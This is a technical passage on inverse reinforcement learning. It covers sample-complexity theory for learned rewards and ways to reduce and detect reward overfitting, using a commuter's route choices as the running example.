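Planning can help on a changed map even if the reward is unrestricted. If the north bridge closes, a clone of the commuter's policy still takes Elm Street on 40% of trips. Planning with the reward log π lowers this to 14%, because that route now depends on the bridge she rarely used. But we don't need IRL for this, since we could clone the policy and use its logarithm as the reward. Errors in the cloned policy would carry over to the reward, and here the prediction for when the north bridge is closed is based on a single trip over the other bridge.

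### How many demonstrations a linear reward needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also calculate how quickly a restricted reward improves with more data. For a linear reward with d features and n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights falls as

d/n

so halving the typical error takes four times as many demonstrations. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

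The result assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the problem is well specified, meaning that the expert is soft-optimal for some reward of this form. The demonstrations must be independent and have a fixed number of steps, and the features and weights must be bounded. Every change in the weights must change the model's behaviour, and n must be above a threshold that depends on the problem.

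A version of the theorem covers random transitions and experts who don't fit the model, but it replaces d with an "effective dimension" that can be much larger. The example with W and L has only one weight, but its effective dimension is 25, so the min-max loss needs about 25 times as many demonstrations as it would if chance outcomes added no noise.

The error is weighted by the curvature of the loss, so errors that strongly affect behaviour count for more. An error of 5 in the reward of the driver's rare detour adds only about 0.001 to the weighted squared error. A model with a small weighted error therefore predicts the expert well where she usually goes, but it can still be very wrong about places she avoids.

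We can use the same theory to decide how flexible a reward should be. For large n, estimating d weights raises the expected loss by about d/(2n). Suppose the commuter really does split her trips 60%, 30% and 10% in the long run. Only one combination of the two mileage weights affects her choices, so d is 1, but treating the bridges alike costs another 0.05. A model with a separate reward for each bridge has no such cost, but its d is 2. The two expected losses are equal when

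0.05 + 1/(2n) = 2/(2n)

which gives n ≈ 10. With fewer trips the mileage model should predict better, despite being wrong about the bridges. These numbers are rough, because the approximation is poor for so few trips. There is a 35% chance that she never takes the south bridge in ten trips, and the more flexible model would then give that bridge a reward of minus infinity.

### Theory for networks

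Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result applies to a neural network if we fix the hidden layers in advance and train only the output layer. Then d is the number of units in the last hidden layer. None of this covers a network whose hidden layers are also trained, and their paper leaves more general rewards to future work.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, study a very wide reward network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Training adjusts only the weights into that layer. They prove that their algorithm gets within ε of a globally optimal reward in O(ε⁻⁸) steps, so halving ε can take 256 times as many steps.

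This rate is measured in optimisation steps, not demonstrations. It addresses the worry that gradient steps might get stuck in a bad local optimum, which is a different problem from overfitting. If the reward that best fits the demonstrations is overfitted, a better optimiser will find it more reliably.

The theory in Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, does count data. Their method first clones the expert's policy with a network of rectified linear units. It then considers all the rewards that fit the cloned policy and picks the one with the smallest mean square over the expert's visits, which settles the ambiguity by convention. If the state has m dimensions and the expert's soft Q values have smoothness β (roughly, the number of times we can differentiate them), the squared error of this reward falls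 as

N^(−2β/(m + 2β))

apart from logarithmic factors. N is the number of steps in one long recording. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent.

This rate is much slower than d/n when the state has many dimensions. With β = 2, halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 128 times as much in 10, and about 262,000 times as much in 32, the size of the dish-rack task. But the rate applies to the hardest functions of a given smoothness, and a network may need far less data if the reward has a simple structure, such as a count of blue cells.

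The result is not directly about the 2015 method, because the network in the result represents the policy and the reward comes later. Belomestny and colleagues also rule out some of the worst overfitting by assuming that every policy they consider gives each action at least some minimum probability, so the reward of an untaken action can't fall to minus infinity. They average the error over the expert's visits, so large errors in states the expert rarely visits can still have little effect on the average.

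*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also starts from a cloned policy. It removes the ambiguity by requiring prior knowledge, such as the average reward of the available actions in each state. Its guarantees apply to many kinds of function, including neural networks, and separate the error in the estimated policy from the error in the values. This separation is useful in practice because better cloning reduces only the policy error.

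### Which remedies address which problem

Weight decay is the most direct remedy for overfitting when the expert never took some of the options. In the example with two streets and ten trips, a prior variance of 1 for each street's reward limits the difference between them to 2.1, which gives the second street a probability of 11%. A variance of 100 allows a difference of 5.8 and lowers that probability to 0.3%. Ten trips are too few to show which is closer to the truth, so it's better to choose the variance by testing on held-out trips than to fix it in advance.

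Weight decay also shrinks accidental preferences, such as the one for the north bridge, but it shrinks real ones too. In places the demonstrations don't visit, it makes the network's extrapolation flatter, which is often safer but adds no information. Wulfmeier and colleagues included weight decay in their objective but reported no results without it, so their experiments don't show how much it helped.

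Early stopping has a similar effect on untaken options, because their rewards fall more and more slowly as training continues. Stopping after 1,000 steps instead of a million halves the gap in the example. Stopping early leaves the rewards of unvisited places close to their initial values, which helps only if the starting weights were sensible. The study that pretrained a network on a hand-made cost map used early stopping for this reason, but did not test it separately.

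Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step, so that the network can't depend on a few units that happen to fit the demonstrations. This could help with distractors, and Wulfmeier and colleagues proposed dropout and ensembles for that purpose as future work. Dropout is less promising for untaken options. If a single hidden unit distinguishes the two streets and dropout removes it half the time, widening the gap between them still lowers the loss, however large the gap already is.

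Dropout also causes a problem specific to IRL, because the planner needs rewards for the whole map at once. If dropout removes different units in different cells, two identical streets get different rewards, and the planner favours the one whose reward happened to be higher. Removing the same units in every cell during each round of planning avoids this.

An ensemble is several networks trained from different starting weights. Averaging them reduces the influence of any one starting point, but they all learn from the same demonstrations and will mostly have the same accidental preferences. Their disagreements are probably more useful than their average, because if a reward varies widely between networks, the demonstrations don't determine it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the demonstrations do determine the reward. In the two-corridor example, every network that started with rewards of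 zero would predict 67% for the new map, even if the expert's true reward implied 80% or 50%.

Of these remedies, only pretraining on a hand-made cost map supplies information about unvisited places. Rewards in those places have little effect on the likelihood of recorded trips, which may be why pretraining improved the predicted paths in Milton Keynes more than it improved the likelihood, but one experiment can't confirm this explanation. Pretraining can also leave the designer's mistakes in the network where no demonstrations correct them.

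Wulfmeier and colleagues had suggested a different kind of pretraining in 2015. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own inputs, would first learn features from unlabelled data, and the demonstrations would then only have to refine them. This should reduce the number of demonstrations that wide filters need, but it provides no rewards for unvisited places. It also favours features that help reconstruct the input, some of which may be irrelevant to the expert.

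### Detecting overfitting

The simplest check for overfitting is to compare the training loss with the loss on held-out demonstrations. This works well for detecting errors in the rewards of options the expert never took in training. If the model's reward for the second street is 14.5 too low, a single held-out trip on that street adds about 14.5 to the total loss, or 0.7 to the average over 20 trips. Similar errors may explain the poor likelihood of Google's model with a separate reward for each connection.

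The held-out demonstrations have to be independent of the training ones, unlike the overlapping clips from Milton Keynes. Holding out whole trips is better than holding out clips, and holding out whole neighbourhoods is better still.

Held-out likelihood tests only the policy, and errors in rarely visited places hardly change the likelihood. To test the reward, we have to plan with it in a different environment. Chen and colleagues give a related reason for learning the reward directly. Some methods learn soft Q values and derive the reward from them, which mixes the reward with the transition probabilities. They can imitate the expert well but be inaccurate when the transitions change.

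Wulfmeier and colleagues tested transfer to new gridworlds specifically to expose overfitting. These grids suit that test because reward shaping can't cause a poor result on them.

With human experts, we can instead measure the likelihood of their trips in another town or during a road closure. A poor score is harder to interpret here because it could come from overfitting, ambiguity, a missing feature or a wrong model of the expert. To narrow this down, we can train on 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations from the original map and repeat the transfer test each time. If the score keeps improving, overfitting is at least part of the problem and more demonstrations are worth collecting. If it levels off while the held-out likelihood on the original map is good, more of the same data probably won't help, and recording the expert in a different environment would be better.
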